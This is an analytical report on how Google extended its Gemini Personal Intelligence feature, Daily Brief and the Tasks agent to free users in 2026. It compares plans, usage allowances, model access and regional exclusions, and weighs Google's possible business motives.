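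Google gives no reason for the exceptions on the overview page. The usual explanation for Europe is privacy law. Simons, for instance, wrote that Tasks was unavailable in Europe "ostensibly due to privacy regulations in the region", but this was Simons's inference. Woodward did not confirm it, saying only "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next… stay tuned!"

The inference is plausible because Personal Intelligence combines emails, photos and search history, and European regulators take a close interest in how large companies combine personal data. But it is not a complete explanation. The feature is off by default and users choose which apps to connect, so a consent requirement would not obviously rule it out. Google might instead be waiting to finish a legal review, or want to avoid a dispute with regulators over a beta, though these are also guesses.

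The lack of free access to Personal Intelligence in Nigeria is harder to explain. TechCabal reported in May that Google had made its new default Gemini model available there at no extra cost, along with a redesigned Search box. Google was therefore willing to offer free AI products in Nigeria but was holding back Personal Intelligence. European law can't be the reason, and Google has not given another.

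The December expansion of Tasks did not end the European exclusion. *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that it left out the United Kingdom and the EU, and Kárník wrote on 5 December that the Czech Republic and the rest of the EEA were still waiting. These reports concern Tasks, so they don't directly show that Personal Intelligence was still unavailable in Europe that week. But Google had listed the same region as an exception for Personal Intelligence a week earlier, and nothing suggests that this had changed. Woodward also gave no date for "next", which referred to Tasks.

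### Free access by product and place

The dates below are for free users with personal accounts. "By" means access had probably begun on or before that date.

| Product | Place | Date of free access | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | Nearly 200 countries and territories | Rollout announced 19 May 2026 | Strong for the rollout as a whole, weaker for any one country |
| AI Mode | EEA, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Unclear | Google's I/O list did not name the countries |
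| AI Mode | Nigeria | Unclear | TechCabal gave contradictory information |
| Gemini app | India | Probably between 26 May and 17 November | Moderate: a subscription notice in May, then free Tasks |
| Gemini app | Australia | By 17 November | Moderate from free Tasks, weak for a start in May |
| Gemini app | Canada, Japan, South Korea | By 17 November | Moderate but indirect: free Tasks |
| Gemini app | Brazil, Malaysia, most of the Arab world | By 2 December | Weak: probable inclusion in the wider Tasks rollout |
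| Gemini app | EEA, Switzerland, United Kingdom, Nigeria | Not available as of 28 November | Strong: Google's own list of exceptions |
| Gemini in Chrome | Outside the United States | No date established | Very weak: free browser assistant in India, with no mention of Personal Intelligence |

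## What free users received and what stayed limited to subscribers

As far as Google's documentation shows, free users of the Gemini app can connect the same Google apps to Personal Intelligence as subscribers can. The main differences are that free users can't choose which model answers them and that they reach a usage limit sooner. Google also built three features on Personal Intelligence (personalised images, a morning summary called Daily Brief, and the agent Gemini Spark) and gave each to subscribers first. Free users in the United States had all three by December 2026. Outside the United States, there is good evidence of free access only for the agent.

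### Apps, past chats and platforms

Google does not appear to reserve any of the Gemini app's six Google connections, or its connections to other companies' apps, for subscribers. In May, Google said that OpenTable, Canva and Instacart would reach "all eligible users" within weeks. The restrictions it gave were that OpenTable and Instacart worked only in US English, and Canva only in English, of any variety.

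Past chats, which Google renamed "memories" in March, also work on free accounts. Free users switching from a rival assistant can import its memories by asking it for a summary and pasting that into Gemini, or by uploading a ZIP file of old conversations. Someone who does this starts with more personal context than a new subscriber.

Free users and subscribers can use the feature on the same platforms. Over the summer, Google added it to Gemini Live, the app's voice mode. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) mentions no paid plan in its item on Gemini Live.

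### Which models answer free users

Woodward wrote in January that Personal Intelligence works with every model in the Gemini menu. That may still be true, but the menu has offered free users only one model since October.

Until then, free users could choose between models. In the spring, they could select Fast, Thinking or Pro, with what Google called "basic access" to Thinking and Pro, the stronger two. Google released 3.5 Flash to everyone in May and 3.6 Flash in July. Between those releases, free users also gained a setting that makes Gemini spend longer on an answer, according to Android Authority's *Google brings Gemini's 'Extended' thinking to everyone, no subscription needed*.

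Then Google cut back. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, reported that from 9 October free users would get only Flash-Lite, the lightest of Google's current models. AI Plus subscribers would keep Flash and Flash-Lite but lose the Pro models, while AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers would lose nothing. (Mehta's article gives the free model as 3.1 Flash-Lite in its summary and 3.5 Flash-Lite in its main text.)

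Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, wrote that free users could no longer switch models manually and that "Auto" was officially their only option. All users, including free users, gained a choice of effort levels. A higher level should give a more careful answer, but it uses up the allowance faster.

Auto gives free users access to Gemini 4 Hydrogen as well as Flash-Lite. Google released Hydrogen, a model for everyday tasks, on 12 November. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (凤凰网, 2026), Auto selects Hydrogen based on the prompt. Google says the model can draw on information in Gmail and Drive. Hydrogen scored 51 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 50 for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google aims at harder problems. Free users may therefore get a very good model for some questions and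 a much lighter one for others.

Subscribers on the upper plans can choose between Gemini 4 models. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 18 November that Neon was rolling out to AI Pro and AI Ultra. AI Plus subscribers did not get Neon at launch, and it is unclear which Gemini 4 models they can choose.

Being limited to a lighter model matters more for some Personal Intelligence questions than others. Finding a booking reference in an email is mostly a search problem, which a light model can probably manage. Working out what a family likes to do on holiday from ten receipts and a folder of photos takes more judgement, and Google's list of known errors includes many misjudgements of this kind. Google has published no accuracy figures by model, so the gap between free and paid answers can only be guessed. A free user who gets a poor answer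 can raise the effort level or try again, but can't switch to a stronger model.

Free users may also have less room for personal material. Before May, Google set the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, at 32,000 tokens for free users, 128,000 for AI Plus and one million for the two upper plans. Google equates a million tokens with about 1,500 pages, so free users would get roughly 48 pages. That is plenty for a hotel booking, since Personal Intelligence gives the model only the pieces it selects as relevant, but it might not be enough for a long conversation that keeps pulling in new emails. It is unconfirmed whether these sizes still applied in December.

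### From daily caps to a five-hour allowance

Google does not list a separate limit for Personal Intelligence. Requests that use personal data count toward the same allowance as other Gemini requests, and Google changed how that allowance works on 17 May.

Under the old system, Fast was open to everyone, and subscribers had a set number of prompts a day for each of the stronger models. Google told free users only that their access to Thinking was basic and that the daily limit might change often, without ever giving a number.

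Under the new system, each request uses up part of an allowance according to the computing work involved, which depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, so somebody who uses Gemini heavily on Monday and Tuesday could run out for the rest of the week. The rules apply to users aged 18 or over, which includes everyone allowed to use Personal Intelligence.

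| Plan | Pro prompts a day, before May | Thinking prompts a day, before May | Overall allowance from May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No number given | No number given | Standard |
| AI Plus | 30 | 90 | 2 times standard |
| AI Pro | 100 | 300 | 4 times standard |
| AI Ultra | 500 | 1,500 | 20 or 80 times standard |

Google gives the AI Ultra allowance as 5 or 20 times that of AI Pro, depending on the version of the plan, and the table converts this to multiples of the free allowance. AI Pro subscribers get four times the free allowance, but Google does not say how many questions the free allowance covers.

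Personal requests probably use more of a user's allowance than ordinary ones. To answer "what should I pack for my trip?", Gemini may have to search for the booking, read several emails and check photos from an earlier holiday. A general question about packing needs none of those steps. Under the old caps, each would have counted as roughly one prompt, although Google warned that long and complex prompts could make users reach the limit sooner. Google has not published how much of the allowance a personal request uses, so users can only find out by watching the usage bars in the app's settings.

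Correcting an over-personalised answer also uses up some of the user's allowance, because each correction is another request in a longer conversation. A free user has a quarter of an AI Pro subscriber's allowance, so a few corrections may use a noticeable share of it.

The change also made reaching a limit worse for free users. Before May, anyone who reached the limit for Thinking or Pro could continue the same chat with Fast. In a guide to the new usage screen, the technology writer David Nield explains that paying users who hit a limit can now use the most basic model until the next reset, while free users have to wait. He adds that Google may restrict free users first when it is short of computing capacity.

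Subscribers have also complained about their usage limits. McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, reported on 4 December that one user had measured their consumption before and after a reset on 1 December, using Google's prices for developers. The user found that the weekly allowance on the larger AI Ultra plan had fallen from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300, and put the smaller plan's allowance at 325. They also found that the five-hour limit was no longer a hard cap and now only evened out the load on Google's machines. Other users said Google's safety checks had counted against their limits.

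These findings come from users, and McNeal quotes no confirmation from Google. They fit the published ratios because 325 is a quarter of 1,300, and the two plans are listed at 5 and 20 times the AI Pro allowance. If the other multiples from May also still hold, AI Pro would get about 65 units a week and a free account about 16. These are rough estimates from one person's measurements, but Google has published nothing better. McNeal's report is about AI Ultra, and it is unclear whether Google changed the allowance for anyone else.

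### Personalised images

Google first offered personalised image generation to subscribers in April. The feature links Personal Intelligence to Nano Banana, Google's image model, so a short prompt can produce a picture suited to the user. On 29 June, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) announced that all eligible users in the United States could use the feature for free.

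Sharon, who leads work on image and video generation for the Gemini app, gives the prompt "design my dream house" as an example. With Personal Intelligence, Gemini looks for the user's tastes in Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, so the user doesn't have to describe them at length. It can also fetch pictures of the user from Google Photos, so the user can request an illustration of "me and my favorite things" without uploading a photo.

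Free users can't make as many images as subscribers. Before May, Google allowed them up to 20 a day, compared with 50 on AI Plus, 100 on AI Pro and 1,000 on AI Ultra, and only subscribers could redo a picture with the stronger Nano Banana Pro. Google now counts images towards the general allowance and lists them among the features that use it up faster. A free user who makes many images may therefore be unable to ask about their email until the next reset.

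Google announced the free version only for the United States, and free access in other countries is unconfirmed.

### Daily Brief

Daily Brief draws on the user's email, calendar and past chats. Its "Top of Mind" section lists the most urgent matters with suggested next steps, and "Look Ahead" covers longer-term goals. The user can draft a reply or schedule an event from the brief. They can also mark items as done or dismiss them, and Gemini uses this feedback in later briefs.

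According to Droid Life (2026), the feature began as Google CC, an experiment that Google started testing at the start of the year. It read a person's inbox and sent them a daily email of dates, deadlines and reminders. Google turned it into a Gemini feature at its May conference and began rolling it out to US subscribers on all three plans on 19 May. In August, Google still described it as a feature for subscribers.

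On 8 September Google dropped the paid requirement for Daily Brief. Thurrott's *Google Expands the Availability of Gemini Daily Brief in the U.S* quoted Google as offering it to "even more Gemini app users for free in the U.S." Android Authority's *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (2026) noted that Google had also removed the mention of paid plans from its support page, and that the rollout was gradual.

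The other conditions stayed in place. Android Central's *Gemini's Daily Brief drops its subscription fee* reported that users still need Personal Intelligence, Memory and the Workspace connection switched on. The technology site tbreak, writing for readers in the United Arab Emirates, found that Google's support page required users to be 18 or over and in the United States and gave no date for a UAE launch.

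Access to Daily Brief has depended more on where a person lives than on whether they pay. Since September, a free user in Ohio has been able to get a brief, while under that month's rules an AI Ultra subscriber in Dubai or Toronto could not. There is no good evidence that Google has added other countries since.

### Gemini Spark, now called Tasks

Spark moved further from expensive plans to cheaper ones than any other feature. Google had offered an earlier agent, Gemini Agent, to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States in November 2025. It announced Spark on 19 May 2026, first for selected testers and then, over the following weeks, for US AI Ultra subscribers. On 30 June, Spark came to the Mac app, again only for AI Ultra subscribers, and could organise folders and build documents from files on the user's computer.

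*More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reported on 24 July that AI Pro subscribers in the United States had gained access to Gemini Spark, as had AI Ultra subscribers in most other countries. The exceptions were the same as for Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app.

In September, Google began letting AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States use Spark to edit photos, curate albums and run errands on the web, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026). With the user's permission, Spark works through Chrome, using their saved passwords and logged-in accounts. It can schedule a flat viewing or start booking a flight, but a person has to approve any payment. Constantin objected that Europeans were paying the same prices for the same plans without the feature Google was using to sell them, and that Google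 had given no reason.

Free access followed in November, under the name Tasks, and by early December it covered most of the world outside the EEA and the United Kingdom. Switzerland and Nigeria were also excluded in July, and it is unconfirmed whether the December expansion reached them.

It is also unclear how much of Spark free users received. The reports on free Tasks describe work with email, calendars and bills, but they don't establish that free users can have the agent browse the web through Chrome. Google had previously limited that kind of work to its higher-tier plans. Auto browse in Chrome, for example, launched in January for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States.

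The allowance may matter just as much, because a free user might start a task and run out before the agent finishes. An agent on a long job makes many requests to the model, so it probably uses far more computing than a chat does. Google's table of plan multiples has no separate figure for agent use.

### The same trip on two plans

Suppose two people in the United States are each planning a long weekend in New Orleans in December 2026. Both have flight and hotel bookings in Gmail and photos of past vacations in Google Photos. One is a free user and the other subscribes to AI Pro.

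Free users and subscribers set up Personal Intelligence the same way, by connecting Workspace and Photos. Both can then ask Gemini to find their bookings and arrange them in a timeline. The free user's request goes to whichever model Auto selects, perhaps Hydrogen, while the subscriber can choose Neon. For a task this simple, the results may well be the same.

Next, the free user and the subscriber ask for restaurants and outings that suit them, based on past reservations and photos. Gemini has to infer each person's tastes, so the stronger model and a higher effort level may each help. Both can raise the effort level, but doing so uses a larger share of the free user's allowance.

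The free user is likely to reach a limit during the planning session. If the session takes half of the subscriber's five-hour allowance, the same work on the same model would take twice the free user's allowance, so the free user would have to stop about halfway through. In practice they would probably get somewhat further, because Auto may pick lighter models that use less of the allowance. They would then have to wait for the reset, which could be up to five hours away, or longer if they have also used up their weekly allowance. A subscriber who reached the limit would drop to the basic model and keep going.

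A free user and an AI Pro subscriber can each get a picture of themselves on a Mississippi steamboat for free from a single prompt, as long as they have allowance left. Both can also ask Tasks to put their plans in their calendar. The AI Pro subscriber has been able to have the agent go to a tour company's website and begin a booking since September. The free user may or may not have that option.

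On the morning of the flight, each can get a Daily Brief with the departure time and any message from the hotel.

If the two had lived in Kuala Lumpur, both could probably have done the planning and used Tasks, but neither would have had a Daily Brief under the September rules. In Berlin, neither could have used Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app.

### Features by plan and country in December 2026

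The table covers the Gemini app and adult users with personal accounts.

| Feature | Free users | Subscribers | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence | United States; probably most other countries where subscribers have it | All plans, except in the EEA, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria | When free access began in each country outside the United States |
| Choice of model | Auto only, which can select Gemini 4 Hydrogen | AI Pro and AI Ultra can choose, with Neon among the options | How often Auto selects Hydrogen; which Gemini 4 models AI Plus includes |
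| Usage allowance | Standard, with a wait at the limit | 2, 4, and 20 or 80 times standard, with a basic model at the limit | The size of the standard allowance; whether the multiples from May still hold |
| Personalised images | United States | United States | Access in other countries, free or paid |
| Daily Brief | United States | United States | Whether Google has added countries since September |
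| Tasks (formerly Spark) | About 190 countries and territories, not including the EEA or the United Kingdom | The same | Switzerland and Nigeria; how much a free user can do before reaching the limit |
| Web errands through Chrome | No good evidence of access | AI Pro and AI Ultra in the United States | Whether free Tasks includes them |

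## How free access fits Google's subscription business

By December 2026, adults in the United States could use Personal Intelligence, Daily Brief and Tasks in the Gemini app for free. Google still charged for a larger allowance, stronger models, more storage, a few agent features, and extras such as YouTube with fewer adverts. It has explained only part of its reasoning, and the rest has to be inferred from its prices, financial results and executives' remarks.

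### What the plans cost

In early 2026 Google's US prices had a large gap in the middle. AI Plus cost $7.99 a month and AI Pro $20, and the next step up was AI Ultra at $250. According to Engadget's *Google cuts the price of its AI Plus plan*, AI Plus arrived in January as a cheaper way to get the Gemini 3 Pro model, with much stricter limits than AI Pro. (That must have been the US launch, because Google mentions the plan in its release notes for November 2025.)

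On 19 May, Google announced a $100 version of AI Ultra and cut the $250 version to $200 in *Everything new in our Google AI subscriptions* (Google, 2026). Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* reported the same prices. In June, Google cut AI Plus to $4.99 and doubled its storage to 400 GB, 9to5Google (2026) reported. Google also gave the AI Plus name to its $9.99 plan, which has 2 TB of storage.

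Google kept AI Pro at $20 but added benefits to the plan. Subscribers got 5 TB of storage in April, and in May those in some countries got YouTube Premium Lite, which Google values at $8.99 a month. US prices do not appear to have changed again by early December.

The allowances below come from Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* (2026). The last column is the current price divided by the allowance, where one unit is a free user's allowance.

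| Plan | Monthly price before 19 May | Monthly price since June | Allowance | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus (smallest storage) | $7.99 | $4.99 | 2 | $2.50 |
| AI Pro | $20 | $20 | 4 | $5.00 |
| AI Ultra, lower tier | Not on sale | $100 | 20 | $5.00 |
| AI Ultra, higher tier | $250 | $200 | 80 | $2.50 |

For someone who only wants to ask Gemini more questions, the cheapest and most expensive plans are the best value, and AI Pro costs twice as much per unit. This comparison slightly understates AI Pro's value because it leaves out the plan's extras. Someone who would have bought YouTube Premium Lite anyway is effectively paying about $11 for the rest, or $2.75 per unit.

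Since June, Google has changed what subscribers get. In October it removed the Pro models from AI Plus, although they had been one of the plan's selling points in January. If one user's December measurements are right, the weekly allowance on the $200 plan also fell by about 40%, after Google had cut that plan's price by about 20% in May.

### What Google tells people they are paying for

In its May post, Google called a subscription a "VIP pass" and listed higher limits, new models, storage, Daily Brief, the Spark agent, an AI-sorted Gmail inbox and YouTube benefits. The post did not name Personal Intelligence, which free users in the United States had been getting for two months, but two of the listed features, Daily Brief and Spark, relied on the same personal data.

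Some of these benefits were less exclusive than they looked. Google listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as a subscriber benefit, but wrote in its release notes the same day that the model was rolling out to everyone. Daily Brief and Spark later became free too, so people who subscribed in May for either one were mostly paying to get it sooner.

An American who subscribed to AI Pro on 14 January to get Personal Intelligence early would have made three monthly payments by 17 March, totalling about $60. Subscribers abroad could get the feature on AI Plus from April. At US prices, someone who subscribed from 14 April until 17 November, the latest likely date for free access in countries such as India and Canada, would have paid about $46. Local prices differ, and free access may have come months earlier, so the real cost could have been much lower.

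### Did subscribers always come first?

Four features in this table later became free, and Google offered each of them to subscribers first. "Paid start" is the date Google announced the feature for subscribers, and "free start" is the date it announced free access.

| Feature in the Gemini app | Paid start | Free start | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence, United States | 14 January | 17 March | 62 |
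| Personalised images, United States | April | 29 June | 60 to 89 |
| Daily Brief, United States | 19 May | 8 September | 112 |
| Spark, later Tasks, United States | 19 May | 17 November | 182 |
| Personal Intelligence, India | 14 April | Probably between 26 May and 17 November | 42 to 217 |

The figure for Spark is slightly too high because AI Ultra subscribers waited at least another week after the announcement. The Keyword (2026), a marketing newsletter, gave the US wait for Personal Intelligence as "roughly seven weeks", but it was 62 days, or almost nine weeks.

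The US waits got longer over the year. Perhaps Google keeps a feature for subscribers longer if it costs more to run, which would fit Spark because it is an agent. But with only four features, it's easy to see a pattern that isn't there. The features are also related, since personalised images and Daily Brief need Personal Intelligence and Google could hardly have made them free before it.

Looking only at features that became free also overstates the pattern. Auto browse in Chrome was still limited to AI Pro and AI Ultra when it reached India in October, more than eight months after its US launch, and there is no sign of a free version anywhere. Deep Think, a slow reasoning mode for hard problems in science and maths, was limited to AI Ultra subscribers both in December 2025 and when Google upgraded it in February. Spark's web errands were also paid, but they only launched in September.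 By early December they had been out for less time than Daily Brief had when it became free, so it is too early to count them as permanently paid.

Other features, including the Mac app and the tool for importing chats from rival assistants, never had a paid stage. Even Personal Intelligence seems to have launched without one in AI Mode outside the United States.

Free access to models, by contrast, shrank. In November 2025 Google gave everyone Gemini 3 Pro, then its best model, and a subscription only raised the limits. On 9 October 2026 it removed the Pro and Flash models from free accounts. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google gave no reason in its help pages. On 13 October Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which consumers could use only on AI Pro and AI Ultra. Free users regained some access in November, when Auto began sending some of their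 questions to Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Free users gained features in 2026 but lost their choice of models. Based on these cases, a new Gemini feature that uses personal data will probably go to subscribers first, and it has a fair chance of becoming free in the United States within about six months. The cases are little help in predicting an exact date or what will happen in other countries.

### Google's stated reason was testing

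Testing is the only motive Google has stated. Woodward spoke of learning from a limited group, and Fortune reported at launch that Google was asking users to rate personalised answers with the thumbs-down button. Google also presents early access as a perk, telling buyers of the $100 plan in its release notes that they would get new features first, "helping them shape the future of AI".

A careful start made sense given the errors Google admitted at launch, but the need for testing doesn't explain why the testers had to be subscribers. Google could have picked a random sample of free users, who would have been more like the people it eventually wanted to reach. Perhaps it expected subscribers to use Gemini more and send more feedback, though it hasn't said so.

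Google also hasn't said what it learned during the paid stage, or how accurate the feature had to be before it would open it to free users. It was still calling Personal Intelligence a beta in late November, long after free users got access. The need for testing plausibly explains why Google started with a small group, but it doesn't explain much about why the paid stage ended when it did.

### More than a billion users and an unknown number of subscribers

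The Keyword argued in March that Google had put adoption ahead of subscription revenue, in line with its habit of building up Gemini's user base before making money from it. Google has not confirmed this outside analysis, but it is consistent with the Gemini app's growth. The app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, more than 750 million in the fourth, 900 million in May 2026, 950 million in July and over a billion by late October.

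How much of this growth came from Personal Intelligence is unclear. Most of the increase came before there was good evidence of free access in the app outside the United States, and growth slowed to about 5% in a quarter after July. The US figures are more suggestive of an effect. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement company Comscore that Gemini's share of prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Free users got Personal Intelligence in the middle of that period, but Google also released new models and other features then. Comscore did not disclose how many people it measured.

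In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet cited the figure of 950 million users, then said that users "love" Daily Brief and Spark. Both were available only to subscribers at the time, so most of those 950 million people could not have used either. Pichai did not give the number of AI subscribers in his prepared remarks.

Rijo found no figures for paid AI subscribers or Gemini app revenue in Alphabet's third-quarter results. The nearest available number is from October 2025, when PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* reported Pichai saying that the company had passed 300 million paid subscriptions. YouTube Premium and Google One, the company's storage and membership service, led that total, so it doesn't show how many people pay for Gemini.

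Without a subscriber count, nobody outside Google can work out whether free access cost it sales or helped it find customers. If 1% of a billion users paid $20 a month for AI Pro, Google would bring in $200 million a month, or $600 million a quarter. Its search advertising brought in $63.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a PPC Land report that Rijo links to. To match that, Google would need more than a billion subscribers at $20 a month, which is about the number of people who use the Gemini app.

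### Charging for computing

The compute-based allowances that began in May suggest Google would rather charge people for how much computing they use than for access to their own data. That month, Google also said AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers would soon be able to buy extra credits in the Gemini app if they ran out.

Under this system, a free feature can help sell subscriptions. A free user who lets Gemini search their email and photos will probably ask more questions, and more demanding ones, and so reach the limit sooner. Tasks could have the same effect. This is an inference, because Google has published no figures on how many people upgrade after reaching a limit.

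Cost may also help explain the timing. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning that demand for its models exceeded its computing capacity. He also said that AI Mode's answers had become cheaper to produce than at any time since its launch. Alphabet's shared AI research costs rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo. A company short of capacity has good reason to try an expensive feature on a small group and expand access when cheaper models arrive. Woodward's statement that new Gemini models made the wider release of free Tasks possible fits this explanation. The October cut also fits, since it moved free users to the lightest models a few weeks before Google gave them an agent.

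### Keeping people with Google

The US Department of Justice, which has sued Google over its dominance in search, published undated internal notes on how Google executives weighed Gemini against Search. The notes summarise a discussion involving Nick Fox, now the senior vice president in charge of Google's knowledge and information products. Fox saw three possibilities: Search keeps its traffic, loses it to Gemini, or loses it to ChatGPT. He preferred that Search keep its traffic, but thought Google should support the shift to Gemini because losing traffic to ChatGPT would be the worst outcome.

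If Fox's reasoning still holds, Google does not lose out when a free user who would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT moves from Search to Gemini. After the May conference, Fox accepted that the Gemini app and Search overlap, and PPC Land reported that Google was allowing the overlap on purpose.

Personal Intelligence gives people a reason to stay, since it works best for those who already keep their email, photos and calendar with Google. The import tool has a similar purpose. Google said it built the tool so that people switching from another assistant wouldn't have to start from scratch. The notes are older than Personal Intelligence and don't mention it, so they show how Fox thought about competition in general but not why Google made this feature free.

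### Advertising in the Gemini app

Google's public position on advertising in the Gemini app softened over the year. In late 2025 Dan Taylor, its vice president of global ads, told Business Insider that there were "no plans for ads in the Gemini app", PPC Land reported. In January Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said the same. Search Engine Land reported that Hassabis questioned how adverts would fit into such a personal assistant, since its recommendations have to be unbiased. It also noted that Taylor had earlier said adverts would not come to Gemini in 2026.

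Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* reports that by March Fox was telling WIRED that Google was "not ruling them out". He said lessons from adverts in AI Mode would "likely carry over" to Gemini. The Keyword reported second-hand that Fox called the connection between Personal Intelligence and advertising "TBD" and said private information would stay private.

On 5 December, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* reported on a Google DeepMind job listing for an engineering director to develop adverts for the Gemini app (Dosi, 2026). Two days later, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* added that the work would involve using several messages in a chat to match a user with relevant adverts (Horne, 2026). Google had changed the job title to make it less explicit but kept the description of the advertising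 work.

This is good evidence that Google is preparing for adverts in the app, but it does not show when they will start or whether subscribers will see them. It doesn't contradict Taylor, since a director hired in December would be working on adverts for 2027 or later. Google's formal position is still that it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts, as stated in its October privacy notice.

The listing matters for Personal Intelligence because a chat can contain personal data the user never typed, such as a hotel booking Gemini found in Gmail. An advertising system with access only to the chat could then obtain details of the trip. It is not known whether Google would exclude such details.

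Google may have made Personal Intelligence free in order to advertise to more people, but the evidence is inconclusive. The order of the launches gives some support to this explanation. AI Mode, where Google was already testing adverts, got free Personal Intelligence abroad in one announcement, while free users of the Gemini app, which had no adverts, waited longer in most places. But AI Mode's falling costs could also explain the difference. The colleague in the Justice Department notes wanted to make money from Gemini with adverts "ASAP", so the idea existed inside Google early on, but the notes don't show that it motivated this decision.

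### OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple

The Keyword wrote in March that no other large AI company let free users connect such a wide range of personal data. It said Microsoft's Copilot used personal data mainly for business accounts and ChatGPT could not reach a Gmail inbox. Both statements were already too strong, because OpenAI had announced Gmail and Google Calendar connections for paying ChatGPT users in August 2025, and Microsoft had announced Outlook and Gmail connections for the consumer version of Copilot that October. Google still stood out for combining email with photos, YouTube history and Search activity on a free account. It is unclear what OpenAI and Microsoft charged for their connections by December 2026.

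OpenAI was quicker to turn to advertising. Evans (2026), in the technology business newsletter *18 January 2026*, reported that OpenAI's decision to introduce adverts came in the same week as Google's launch of Personal Intelligence.

Apple is both a competitor and a customer. Evans reported that Apple's rebuilt assistant would use Google's Gemini models, running on Apple's devices and Apple-controlled servers so that Google would not see users' data. Apple has traditionally included Siri in the price of the device and could do the same with the new assistant. In March, The Keyword wrote that a broad release might not come until late 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Apple charges extra for any of the assistant's personal features.
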